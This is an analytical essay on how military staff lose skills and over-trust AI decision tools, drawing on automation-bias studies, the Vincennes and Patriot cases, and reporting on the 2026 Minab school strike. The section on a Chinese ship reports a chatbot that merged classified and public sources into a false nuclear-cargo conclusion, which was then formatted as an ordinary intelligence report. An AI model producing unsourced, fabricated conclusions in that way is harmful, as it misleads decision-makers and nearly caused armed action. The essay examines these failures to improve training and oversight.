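An officer who has forgotten how to run a map board and one who never learned may do equally badly in an outage, but they need different training. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an example of each. When a group of accountants lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant learned less from the task, averaging 50 percent on a quiz afterwards against 67 percent for the others, and did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code.

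The experiment covered one short task and an immediate quiz, so it can't show what years of such work would do. But staff officers need to be able to diagnose errors to catch a tool's mistakes. A lieutenant who has only confirmed the tool's labels may have identified very few vehicles unaided, even after seeing ten thousand.

People usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it the first time. The artillery school's courses reflect this, since captains reviewing manual gunnery get far fewer hours of it than new lieutenants. A headquarters can find out which officers need only a refresher and which need the full course by giving each one an unannounced test, coaching everyone for an hour and testing them again. Those who recover quickly need only the refresher.

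Soon after a force adopts a tool, it still has older officers who can teach the manual method, as senior surgeons did after the ransomware attack. Once those officers retire, nobody can teach it, so it makes sense to record their methods and train instructors before then.

### From a forgetting curve to a schedule

How often a staff should practise depends on how fast the skill fades and how far the commander will let it fall. A simple curve shows the connection. It is an illustration, since the studies do not establish its exact shape. Suppose that without practice people lose half of what training gave them every H months. After t months, the share they have left is 2^(−t/H). If m is the smallest share the commander will accept, the staff has to practise at least every

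t = H × log₂(1/m) months.

The table uses the 2025 review's figures of 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. The 3-month column is an assumption, included for judgement that fades faster.

| Smallest acceptable share of the training gain | Half lost in 3 months | Half lost in 6.5 months | Half lost in 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | every 2 weeks | every month | every 2 months |
| 80% | every month | every 2 months | every 4 months |
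| 70% | every 6 to 7 weeks | every 3 months | every 6 to 7 months |
| 50% | every 3 months | every 6 months | every 13 months |

The share m applies to the gain from training, not to the score. Suppose an untrained staff puts 45 percent of units in the right place on a paper map and a freshly trained one 95 percent. If the commander requires at least 85 percent, the staff has to keep 40 of the 50 points it gained, so m is 0.8 and it should practise every two months. If the commander requires 90 percent, m is 0.9 and the staff should practise every month. Raising the minimum by those five points doubles the practice time, from about 18 hours a year to 36 if each session takes three hours.

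The intervals depend on the shape of the forgetting curve. If the staff lost the same amount every month, it would take about 2.6 months rather than 2.1 to fall to 80 percent. If it forgot a lot in the first week, as many people did in the laboratory, it would have to practise sooner. A headquarters should therefore replace the borrowed H with one measured on its own staff. A staff that still has 75 percent of its gain after three months without practice has an H of about seven months, and must practise every ten weeks to stay at or above 80 percent. The measurement should use only the first attempt in a session, because people relearn as the session goes on and would get no warm-up before an outage.

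An average can also hide a weak shift. If the day staff keeps 95 percent of its training gain and the night staff keeps 65, the average is 80 percent, but the commander can rely only on the day staff. New arrivals have no training gain to maintain, so they need the full course when they join instead of the next refresher.

Different skills need practice at different intervals. A brigade might drill the whole switch to paper every month or two, and practise well-learned physical tasks, such as putting up an antenna, less often. Judgement needs the most frequent practice, but analysts can get it during ordinary work, without an outage, by making their own assessment before seeing the tool's answer.

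## How war differs from training

Even a staff that keeps to its practice schedule usually practises rested, on familiar software and without being under attack. In war it will be hurried, tired and afraid, and an enemy will be trying to deceive it. Some of these differences make people check the tool less, while others mainly weaken the fallback.

### Three minutes to decide

Armed forces want faster decisions, and their exercises reward speed. At African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco, the operations centre used Maven. CBS News (2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero as saying that one decision there "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier, but "we did it in three minutes". A human approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire, but CBS News does not report what that person looked at beforehand.

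Adding a ten-minute check to the three-minute decision would have brought it to 13 minutes, which is still nine to fourteen times faster than before. That may be too slow for striking a rocket launcher that is about to drive away, but not for striking a warehouse. Staff who practise at three minutes for every target learn to skip checks they have time for. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions.

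The most direct evidence on haste comes from *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a Wharton business school study in which 485 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. On six of the puzzles, they could consult a chatbot that the experimenters had rigged to give the right answer on some and the tempting one on others. About half the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit.

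The limit made people much worse at the puzzles. On the one they had to solve alone, 46.9 percent were right without the limit and 32.6 percent with it. Those who consulted the chatbot were no more likely to follow its wrong answers with the limit (72.3 percent of the time) than without it (74.6 percent).

Shaw and Nave also pooled this experiment with two others to examine cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Under the time limit, only 6.2 percent rejected its answer and found the right one, about 12 points fewer than without the limit. Another 13.8 percent rejected its answer but gave a different wrong one, so about two thirds of the people who rejected the bad advice under time pressure still got the puzzle wrong. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) writes that the limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI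 rather than overriding it. That matches the pooled odds ratio of 3.19, but the confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, and the change came largely from fewer successful corrections.

In the rule for checking, haste lowered d, the chance that a check catches and corrects the error. Telling a hurried analyst to be suspicious does little to raise d. She needs something that makes the right answer quick to find, such as a second image already open beside the first.

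Good advice also helped hurried people a great deal. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice under the time limit, 71.3 percent solved a puzzle when it was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Of those who worked alone, 32.6 percent solved it. At these rates, hurried people would do better with a chatbot than alone if it was right more than about 35 percent of the time. Without the limit, the threshold is about 44 percent. The comparison is rough because people chose how often to use the chatbot. Taking a reasonably good tool away from a hurried staff would therefore probably cause more errors than it prevented.

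In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the share of a chatbot's wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20.0 to 42.3 percent when they were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they were right. Officers can get such feedback in an exercise, but mostly not in a war, and the experiment didn't test whether the improvement lasts once the feedback stops. Unlike officers, the participants weren't trained for their task, and the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

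Time pressure in military operations also tends to come suddenly. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe long periods of inactivity followed by bursts in which operators must take in a new situation and decide at once. They cite the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where hundreds of alarms came within a short time and the operators settled on several wrong explanations, ignoring readings that contradicted them. According to Cummings and colleagues, a Patriot crew in automatic mode has about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. That is too short to radio another unit and get an answer, so the useful checks have to come earlier, when the crew loads the identification codes and learns which friendly aircraft are due.

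Time pressure also makes fallback procedures less useful. A staff that completes four target files an hour on paper spends 15 minutes on each. If the brigade has planned its attack around three-minute decisions, the paper method can be too slow for the plan even when the staff carries it out perfectly.

### Tired and frightened people

Experiments that kept people awake do not support the idea that tired people rely more on their tools. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* nevertheless lists the end of a shift among the conditions in which people are least likely to catch a tool's errors.

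In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues at the Naval Health Research Center studied 36 military personnel trained to find threats on sonar images of the seabed. Software circled possible targets, and some of the circles were wrong. The operators accepted 26.8 percent of the wrong circles when rested, 21.2 percent after midnight, and 23.1 percent the next morning, when they had been awake for about 24 hours. The results don't show whether the rate changed slightly or not at all. The operators had also had more practice by the later tests, which could have hidden an effect of fatigue.

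Their confidence did become a worse guide to whether they were right. On a five-point scale, their average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5, while their confidence in correct detections stayed the same. This matters when a commander decides which targets need a second look by asking the analyst how sure she is, because her answer is less reliable at the end of a long shift than at the start.

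Engineering students in Berlin became more careful when tired. They worked with the simulated life-support system described earlier, either by day or in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. When the aid gave its first false diagnosis, seven of the 16 students who received it by day followed it, compared with one of 16 at night. At night they also opened 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent by day. They seem to have known that they were impaired and compensated for it. The extra care took effort, since they rated the work as harder and became slower at a second task. When an aid that also carried out repairs was switched off, the students who had used it had more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day. On this evidence, one sleepless night may impair the return to manual work more than it impairs checking the aid.

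War lasts longer than one night. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a review, reports that tired people find even undemanding tasks more stressful and tend to value immediate rewards over later ones. A check takes time now and helps only later, if at all, so this preference for immediate rewards could wear down the care that the Berlin students showed. Researchers at Washington State University assigned 13 of 26 adults to go 62 hours without sleep, according to *sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations*. The task required participants to adapt as circumstances changed. Ferguson, in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, reports that sleep loss may make such adaptation difficult. An officer needs to adapt when a tool that was right all week starts to go wrong, or when an outage makes the morning's plan useless.

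Field studies come closer to war but combine several stresses. In 2005 Harris Lieberman and colleagues reported on 31 men from an elite US Army infantry unit who went through 53 hours of simulated combat in great heat with little sleep or food. Their vigilance, memory and reasoning declined severely. The men didn't use a decision-support tool, so the study doesn't show whether the stress would have made them rely on one more or less.

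Fear is harder to study, because experimenters are rarely allowed to frighten people badly. In 2004, Charles Morgan and colleagues tested 509 military personnel at survival schools, where instructors hold trainees in a mock prison camp. Each trainee went through one interrogation with physical confrontation and one without. A day after their release, trainees were worse at recognising the interrogator from the violent session than the one from the other session, although they had faced him for about 40 minutes. Frightened officers may likewise misremember what a screen showed, which is a reason to write readings down as they appear, on a paper log or otherwise, instead of relying on memory.

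### Errors that almost never come

An exercise lasts days, so its director has to place errors close together, while in service the same errors may be weeks apart. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people working by hand. An exercise with many errors therefore tests people under conditions that make failures easier to catch.

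The laboratory baggage searches described earlier showed that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, and the same is true of professionals at work. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic over several months. Radiologists missed about 30 percent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed about 12 percent. A military exercise resembles that session because the errors people are watching for are more common in it than in war.

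Much of this can happen without any loss of skill or effort. Suppose each item gives an officer a degree of suspicion that she could mark on a scale. Correct items average 0 and wrong ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and she queries everything above a threshold. If a share p of the items is wrong, and letting an error through costs K times as much as querying a correct item, the cheapest threshold is

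1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) / (p × K)).

If K is 100, the best threshold is 0.17 in an exercise where one item in 20 is wrong, so she misses about 3 percent of the errors and queries 43 percent of the correct items. In service, where one item in 500 is wrong, the best threshold rises to 1.80, so she queries fewer than 4 percent of the correct items but misses 42 percent of the errors. People don't calculate this threshold, but experience leads them to query less, because nearly every query turns out to be unnecessary.

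The calculation also shows when the shift is a fault. For a strike, K might be 10,000. Even in service, the best threshold would then let through fewer than 1 percent of errors, but it would also query about 70 percent of correct items. An officer who has slid to the 42 percent that suits routine items is complacent about strikes, even if she did well in the exercise.

Short refreshers may help. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted searches for rare targets with brief bursts in which targets were common and searchers got immediate feedback. The searchers then missed fewer rare targets. A headquarters could do the same with ten minutes of recorded cases at the start of each watch. This would also avoid inserting false items into live work.

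### An enemy who chooses the moment

Errors in most experiments occur at random, but in war an enemy causes them deliberately. In the hour before an attack, he can jam the network, feed false positions to the receivers that still work, and set out decoys. The staff then faces an outage at the same time as errors that trigger no warning.

This makes any error rate estimated from quiet days unreliable. Suppose a tool errs once in 500 outputs on 99 days and once in five on the hundredth, when the enemy attacks. Its average over the period is about one in 250, which sounds excellent. On a quiet day, the ten-minute check from the earlier example is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 6,250 minutes. On the day of the attack, the threshold is 62.5 minutes, so even the fuel forecast is worth checking.

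Deception can also weaken the check itself. An analyst who opens the drone clip to verify a launcher may be looking at a good inflatable copy, and a second analyst will see the same copy. If d falls to 0.1, the figure on the day of the attack rises to 500 minutes, still far below the figure for a quiet day. An analyst would do better to look for signs that are hard to fake, such as fresh tracks, engine heat or a crew that comes and goes.

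Other tricks fool only the machine. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes a test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. Anyone watching the video would have noticed the box moving. But the detector raised no alert, so a staff that looked only at detections would have had no reason to watch the video and would have made an omission error.

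A headquarters can use the enemy's timing as a warning. When jamming starts or a data feed fails, officers should treat the surviving data as suspect and check more of it, although their instinct may be to rely on whatever still works. The fallback also needs protection, because an enemy who jams the data link may jam voice radio too, or use the sudden burst of voice reports to find the command post. Exercises rarely include all of this, because heavy jamming would disrupt civilian aircraft and telephones, and the soldiers who play the enemy know how their own army thinks.

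### New software, old training

Soldiers may train on one version of a tool and fight with another. This could happen with Maven. According to CBS News, its users at African Lion worked through Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, although the defence secretary had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Gupta reports that Pentagon users resisted phasing the model out and estimated that recertification could take 12 to 18 months. A replacement may be better on average but make errors in different places, so officers who have learned where the old model tends to invent things would check the wrong parts of the new model's output.

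A single staff can't measure a new version's error rate quickly enough. It would need to verify about 1,500 outputs to confirm a rate of no more than one in 500, which would take seven and a half weeks at 200 recommendations a week. If updates arrive monthly, the next version arrives before the staff has finished checking the current one. A central team would have to run each version on recorded cases before release and send every headquarters a short list of what has changed.

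Operators need specific warnings about a system's faults. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours, and a growing timing error made it look for an incoming Scud missile in the wrong part of the sky. The battery did not fire, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1992 that the Army had warned users that very long running times could cause the problem, but had not told them how long was too long. An order to restart the system every few hours would probably have saved the soldiers, which training in general scepticism would not have done.

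Software updates disrupt paper fallbacks less, because a map board works the same way after an update. Updates can still cause problems when users switch back to the tool, because a new version may import or timestamp old records differently.

### What delay and dissent cost

In an exercise, an officer who delays a strike to check it loses a few minutes and perhaps some marks. In war, a launcher may fire in full view of everyone while she is checking. The harm from a skipped check may stay hidden until somebody visits the site. Officers therefore see the harm from delay promptly and in public, but they learn the value of checking later, if at all.

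Rank makes objections harder. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents involving crew error and found that in 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge a mistake. The Board didn't count how often crews fail to speak up on flights that land safely, so its figures don't show how much silence adds to the risk. A co-pilot has a strong reason to object because a crash could kill him too, but a captain in a headquarters who doubts a colonel's target usually lacks that reason, because she is many miles from it. She may be just as reluctant to order the switch to paper when the colonel wants the screens back.

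Navy captains in the Persian Gulf had seen how dangerous it could be to hesitate. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had not fired, and the Navy relieved its captain of command and reprimanded him. In July 1988, another captain in the Gulf had a few minutes to decide whether to fire on an approaching aircraft.

### The Vincennes

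On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry and reported its findings in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988). The inquiry found that the crew had misinterpreted the ship's data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The crew believed that a fighter was descending to attack. The first public statement repeated this belief, describing the aircraft as diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information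 on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that it had been climbing at 10,000 feet, inside the corridor.

The crew probably misidentified the airliner because of a real signal. The ship's recordings show that the airliner sent a civilian identification code throughout, but people in the combat centre reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Fogarty thought an operator might have left his equipment set to the airfield, where it picked up a military aircraft. Once the crew had heard "F-14", they interpreted later readings to fit. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment" and named stress as a likely cause.

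The combat system on the Vincennes held correct measurements of a civilian aircraft, but people had to work out from them what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues are therefore imprecise when they describe the system as having correctly identified it. The distinction matters for training because a crew drilled only to distrust the system would have had even less reason to look at the altitude, which was the best evidence against their belief, and would have relied more on colleagues who were calling out wrong information. Unlike the Patriot crew of 2003, who needed to doubt a false symbol on their screen, the Vincennes crew needed to change their minds in response to a correct number on theirs.

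A drill useful to both crews would require someone to check the current belief, whatever its source, against a measurement. In this case, the check could have been two altitude readings taken ten seconds apart. An airliner climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gains more than 300 feet in that time, so the second reading would have shown that the aircraft was not diving.

The equipment made this harder. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive values themselves. Later analysts also noticed that the system had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number could have received correct information about the wrong plane. After the inquiry, the defence secretary announced psychological testing for operators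 and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Stress is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence is indirect because nobody measured the crew's stress at the time. The frigate USS Sides offers a rough comparison. Its crew was tracking the same aircraft without also fighting gunboats, and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. But the two crews differed in more than stress, and operators on the Sides had not made the same false reports.

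At least one person aboard the Vincennes warned that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner. The captain acknowledged the warning but went ahead with the launch. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and the defence secretary had the one administrative censure withdrawn. Whatever the merits of each decision, an ambitious officer could compare this outcome with the treatment of the Stark's captain and conclude that it was safer to fire.

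### Making training resemble war

After the Vincennes incident, the Navy funded a long research programme on tactical decisions under stress. The programme produced stress-exposure training, which James Driskell and Joan Johnston described in 1998. It has three stages. Trainees first learn how stress affects people and what they are likely to feel. They then practise the skills they will need, including ways to control their attention, in calm conditions. Finally, they use those skills under pressure that instructors gradually increase. The order matters because people who face full stress from the start may learn the task badly.

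The evidence is fairly good by the standards of this field. In 1996 Teri Saunders, Driskell and colleagues combined 37 studies of a closely related method, with 1,837 participants. The training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress, with an average correlation of about 0.3 between training and performance. If half of all participants counted as performing well, about 65 percent of trained participants would have done so, compared with 35 percent of untrained ones. In 2001 Driskell, Johnston and Eduardo Salas found that the benefit carried over to new sources of stress and new tasks, which is encouraging because instructors cannot know which pressures a war will bring.

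These studies measured anxiety and performance, not whether people checked a decision-support tool. Better performance could even mean carrying out the tool's advice more smoothly. To train checking, a brigade would have to make it part of the task from the calm stage on. Analysts might first compare labels with clips at their own pace, then in ten minutes, later in three, and eventually after a night without sleep while a colonel presses them to hurry. At every stage, instructors would score both the wrong labels that analysts accepted and the correct ones they rejected. If the analysts stop opening clips when the limit drops to three minutes, the brigade has learned how much time pressure makes them stop checking.

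Exercises can easily copy some of war's conditions. They can reproduce time pressure almost exactly with a clock, and they can keep people awake, within the limits of safety. An exercise of a week or two can't reproduce how rare errors are, because the long run of correct output between them takes months to build up. The only way to reproduce that rarity is to plant errors in a staff's everyday work. An exercise also can't include next year's software, but its director can change the version overnight and see whether anyone asks what is different.

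Authority is a special case because the same colonel commands in the exercise and in the war. If he thanks an officer for holding a strike with good reason, even when the label proves correct, she learns how he will respond next time. If he praises dissent during the exercise but punishes it afterward, she learns to expect punishment for it.

No exercise can reproduce a real enemy's inventiveness, or the fear of dying and of getting one's own people killed. Survival schools come close to reproducing the fear, but trainees there still know that the instructors will let them go. Exercises also cannot reproduce the knowledge that the people on the screen are real. That knowledge might make an officer check more carefully than she did in training, or make her grateful for a tool that seems to have decided for her.

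## The Minab strike and the false report on a Chinese ship in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. That spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Both errors occurred without an outage to signal that something was wrong. The Pentagon has published no findings on either case, so most of the detail comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

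### A school on the site of a naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once been inside a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Military Times, Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by the Los Angeles Times, describes a 2018 image that shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

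In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes, according to Bloomberg. But the note went into a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. That database still classified the site as a Guard facility. In March 2026, people briefed on the early findings told CNN that Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The two accounts agree, but they may not be independent because both sets of sources were close to the same inquiry.

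Central Command's staff put the record into Maven with other possible targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Further human review followed, a process in which intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally all examine a target. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. It adds that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

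Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team, which assesses who lives and works near a target, reviewed the site. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut that team from ten people to one. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

The death toll is uncertain. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives 168 students and 14 teachers, or 182 in all. Military Times therefore has 168 as the minimum total and ARY News has it as the number of students, so at least one of them is probably wrong. The US government had not confirmed any toll when Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe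 into deadly strike on Iranian school* appeared in March.

### What officials have said

In that announcement, Hegseth said that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay its release until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. By 22 November, the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional site's summary of an article in The Atlantic. The Pentagon also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's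 *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN.

Bloomberg reported in September that the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. ARY News writes that the Pentagon did so in March, but this seems to confuse the leaked preliminary findings with an official statement. The administration at first blamed Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* quotes President Trump as saying in June that "mistakes are made". In July he said that nobody might ever be able to say what had happened.

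A UN fact-finding mission is the only official body to have published a finding. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and concluded that the United States had failed "to do everything feasible to verify" the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

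### Old data, or speed and reliance on AI

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, cites former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed people rather than AI. They said the compound was a deliberate target, chosen in advance, and had probably been on a list the United States had built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They said analysts had either missed the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in more information than people can.

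Similar errors happened before Maven existed. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had misidentified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg, who were directly involved in the inquiry, agree that the data was out of date but add several other causes. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to settle the targets. Some staff also relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. If this expectation led them to skip a check, they made an omission error by treating the lack of a warning as a sign that the file was sound.

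Palantir disputes that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. So even if the contract supports Palantir, some staff may have relied on a safeguard that didn't exist.

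The two accounts are mostly compatible, since Semafor's sources explain how the error got into the system and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it. But they disagree about whether AI mattered. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point because its sources had taken part in the inquiry. Albergotti wrote for Semafor less than three weeks after the strike, and his sources were partly describing how such targeting normally works. However, Bloomberg doesn't report how many people over-relied on Maven, or whether any of them handled the Minab file. The officials it cites may also prefer an explanation that spreads the blame.

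Military Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures have little bearing on either account. The reported error at Minab was in a database record, so a system that recognised every vehicle correctly could still have recommended the school as a target.

### One target every 86 seconds

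US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. If each target took 30 minutes to review, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Finishing in one day would require about 21 reviewers working at all times, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts.

But analysts had prepared many of the targets long before, and the final assessment and approval took days rather than hours. At 30 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, which 13 people could complete in five eight-hour days. Central Command could surely have found 13 people before the war, so the number of targets alone doesn't explain why nobody checked this one properly. The cut to the civilian-harm team matters more. Ten people could have reviewed all the targets in just over six working days, while the one who remained would have needed about 63. A full civilian-harm assessment probably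 takes longer than 30 minutes, which would widen the gap.

Preparing targets early reduces the work just before a war, but the information can go out of date. Suppose one site in 1,000 changes from military to civilian use each year. About one in 1,000 files would then be wrong after a year, and about ten after ten years. A staff that can't recheck everything should therefore start with the sites that have gone longest without being examined. If 200 of the 1,000 files were more than five years old, rechecking them at half an hour each would take 100 hours, or one working day for 13 people. This works only if each file records when someone last examined the site itself. If it records only the last edit, correcting a spelling mistake could make old information look current.

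### Changes after the strike

The clearest reported change is to the software. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Palantir had added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. The person said these functions had already caught some anomalies, but Bloomberg gives no figures for how many they caught or missed, or how often they raised false alarms.

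The software's effect depends on whether the staff keeps checking files. Suppose people used to find half of the out-of-date files on their own and the software finds 70 percent. If the two miss files independently, together they find 85 percent. If people stop checking, the figure falls to 70 percent, which is still better than before. But if the software finds only 40 percent and people stop checking, the headquarters finds fewer out-of-date files than it did without the software. Central Command should therefore measure the software's detection rate with planted out-of-date records before its staff comes to rely on it.

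Central Command has announced less about data and review. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the command was working to improve how it limits civilian harm, and in October it held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and some allies, The Straits Times reports. Neither Central Command nor the Pentagon appears to have said publicly whether the system that held the 2019 note is now connected to the targeting database, or whether the civilian-harm team has regained the nine posts it lost.

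### The report on the Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the ship incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Other news outlets relied on CNN's report, so their articles add no independent evidence. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that four people familiar with the episode described it to CNN, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board.

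According to these sources, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. One source said the report had "almost started a war". Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation.

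The US military has not officially confirmed this case. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that supplied the manifest information, did not answer CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond either. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that it's unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

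### How the format hid the source

People who read intelligence reports every day learn to trust the standard format because an analyst has normally gathered and weighed the evidence before writing the report. AI can produce a report in the same format without anyone having done that work.

The chatbot's answer also merged several sources into one conclusion. A reader could not easily have seen whether the claim about nuclear components came from the manifest, an intercepted message or a public website, or had no source. The second use of AI then made the answer look like an ordinary report, so the people planning the boarding had no obvious reason to think a chatbot was involved.

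Those readers may not have been complacent about automation, because as far as they knew they were relying on a colleague. Training them to question AI would have done little unless the report indicated that AI had helped produce it. A better format would attach a source to each claim and mark any conclusion a model had drawn. A reader could then have asked for the line in the manifest that supported the claim about nuclear components.

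It isn't known what checks the report went through before it circulated, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules covers how to verify AI-generated information before the military acts on it. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. People outside the government can't tell how common the problem is because they don't know how many reports analysts write with AI or how many of those are wrong.

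### What could have caught the errors

Choosing the right check is much easier after the event. The reviewers of the Iranian targets had more than 1,000 files and didn't know that one of them was for a school. The two cases are also a poor sample, since one became known because it ended in disaster and the other because people talked to CNN. The verdicts in the table are therefore opinions about what was possible, and no experiment has tested them.

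| Measure | Minab | The ship |
|---|---|---|
| Training with planted errors | Possibly, with out-of-date records | Possibly, if the analyst had it |
| AI education | Possibly, if it covered what Maven did not check | Possibly for the analyst, hardly for the readers |
| Exercise with the tool switched off | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Paper fallback | No, if it used the same database | No |
| Independent source check | Probably | Yes, shortly before the boarding |

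Planted errors would have had to resemble the real ones. The Berlin students' training carried over little to a different kind of failure, so practice on tractors labelled as rocket launchers would probably not have led anyone to ask how old a building's record was. If an instructor had put ten out-of-date records into a training copy of Maven and the software had flagged none of them, the staff would have learned in an afternoon that they were wrong to expect it to. The equivalent for the analyst would have been practice with chatbot answers that went beyond their source documents.

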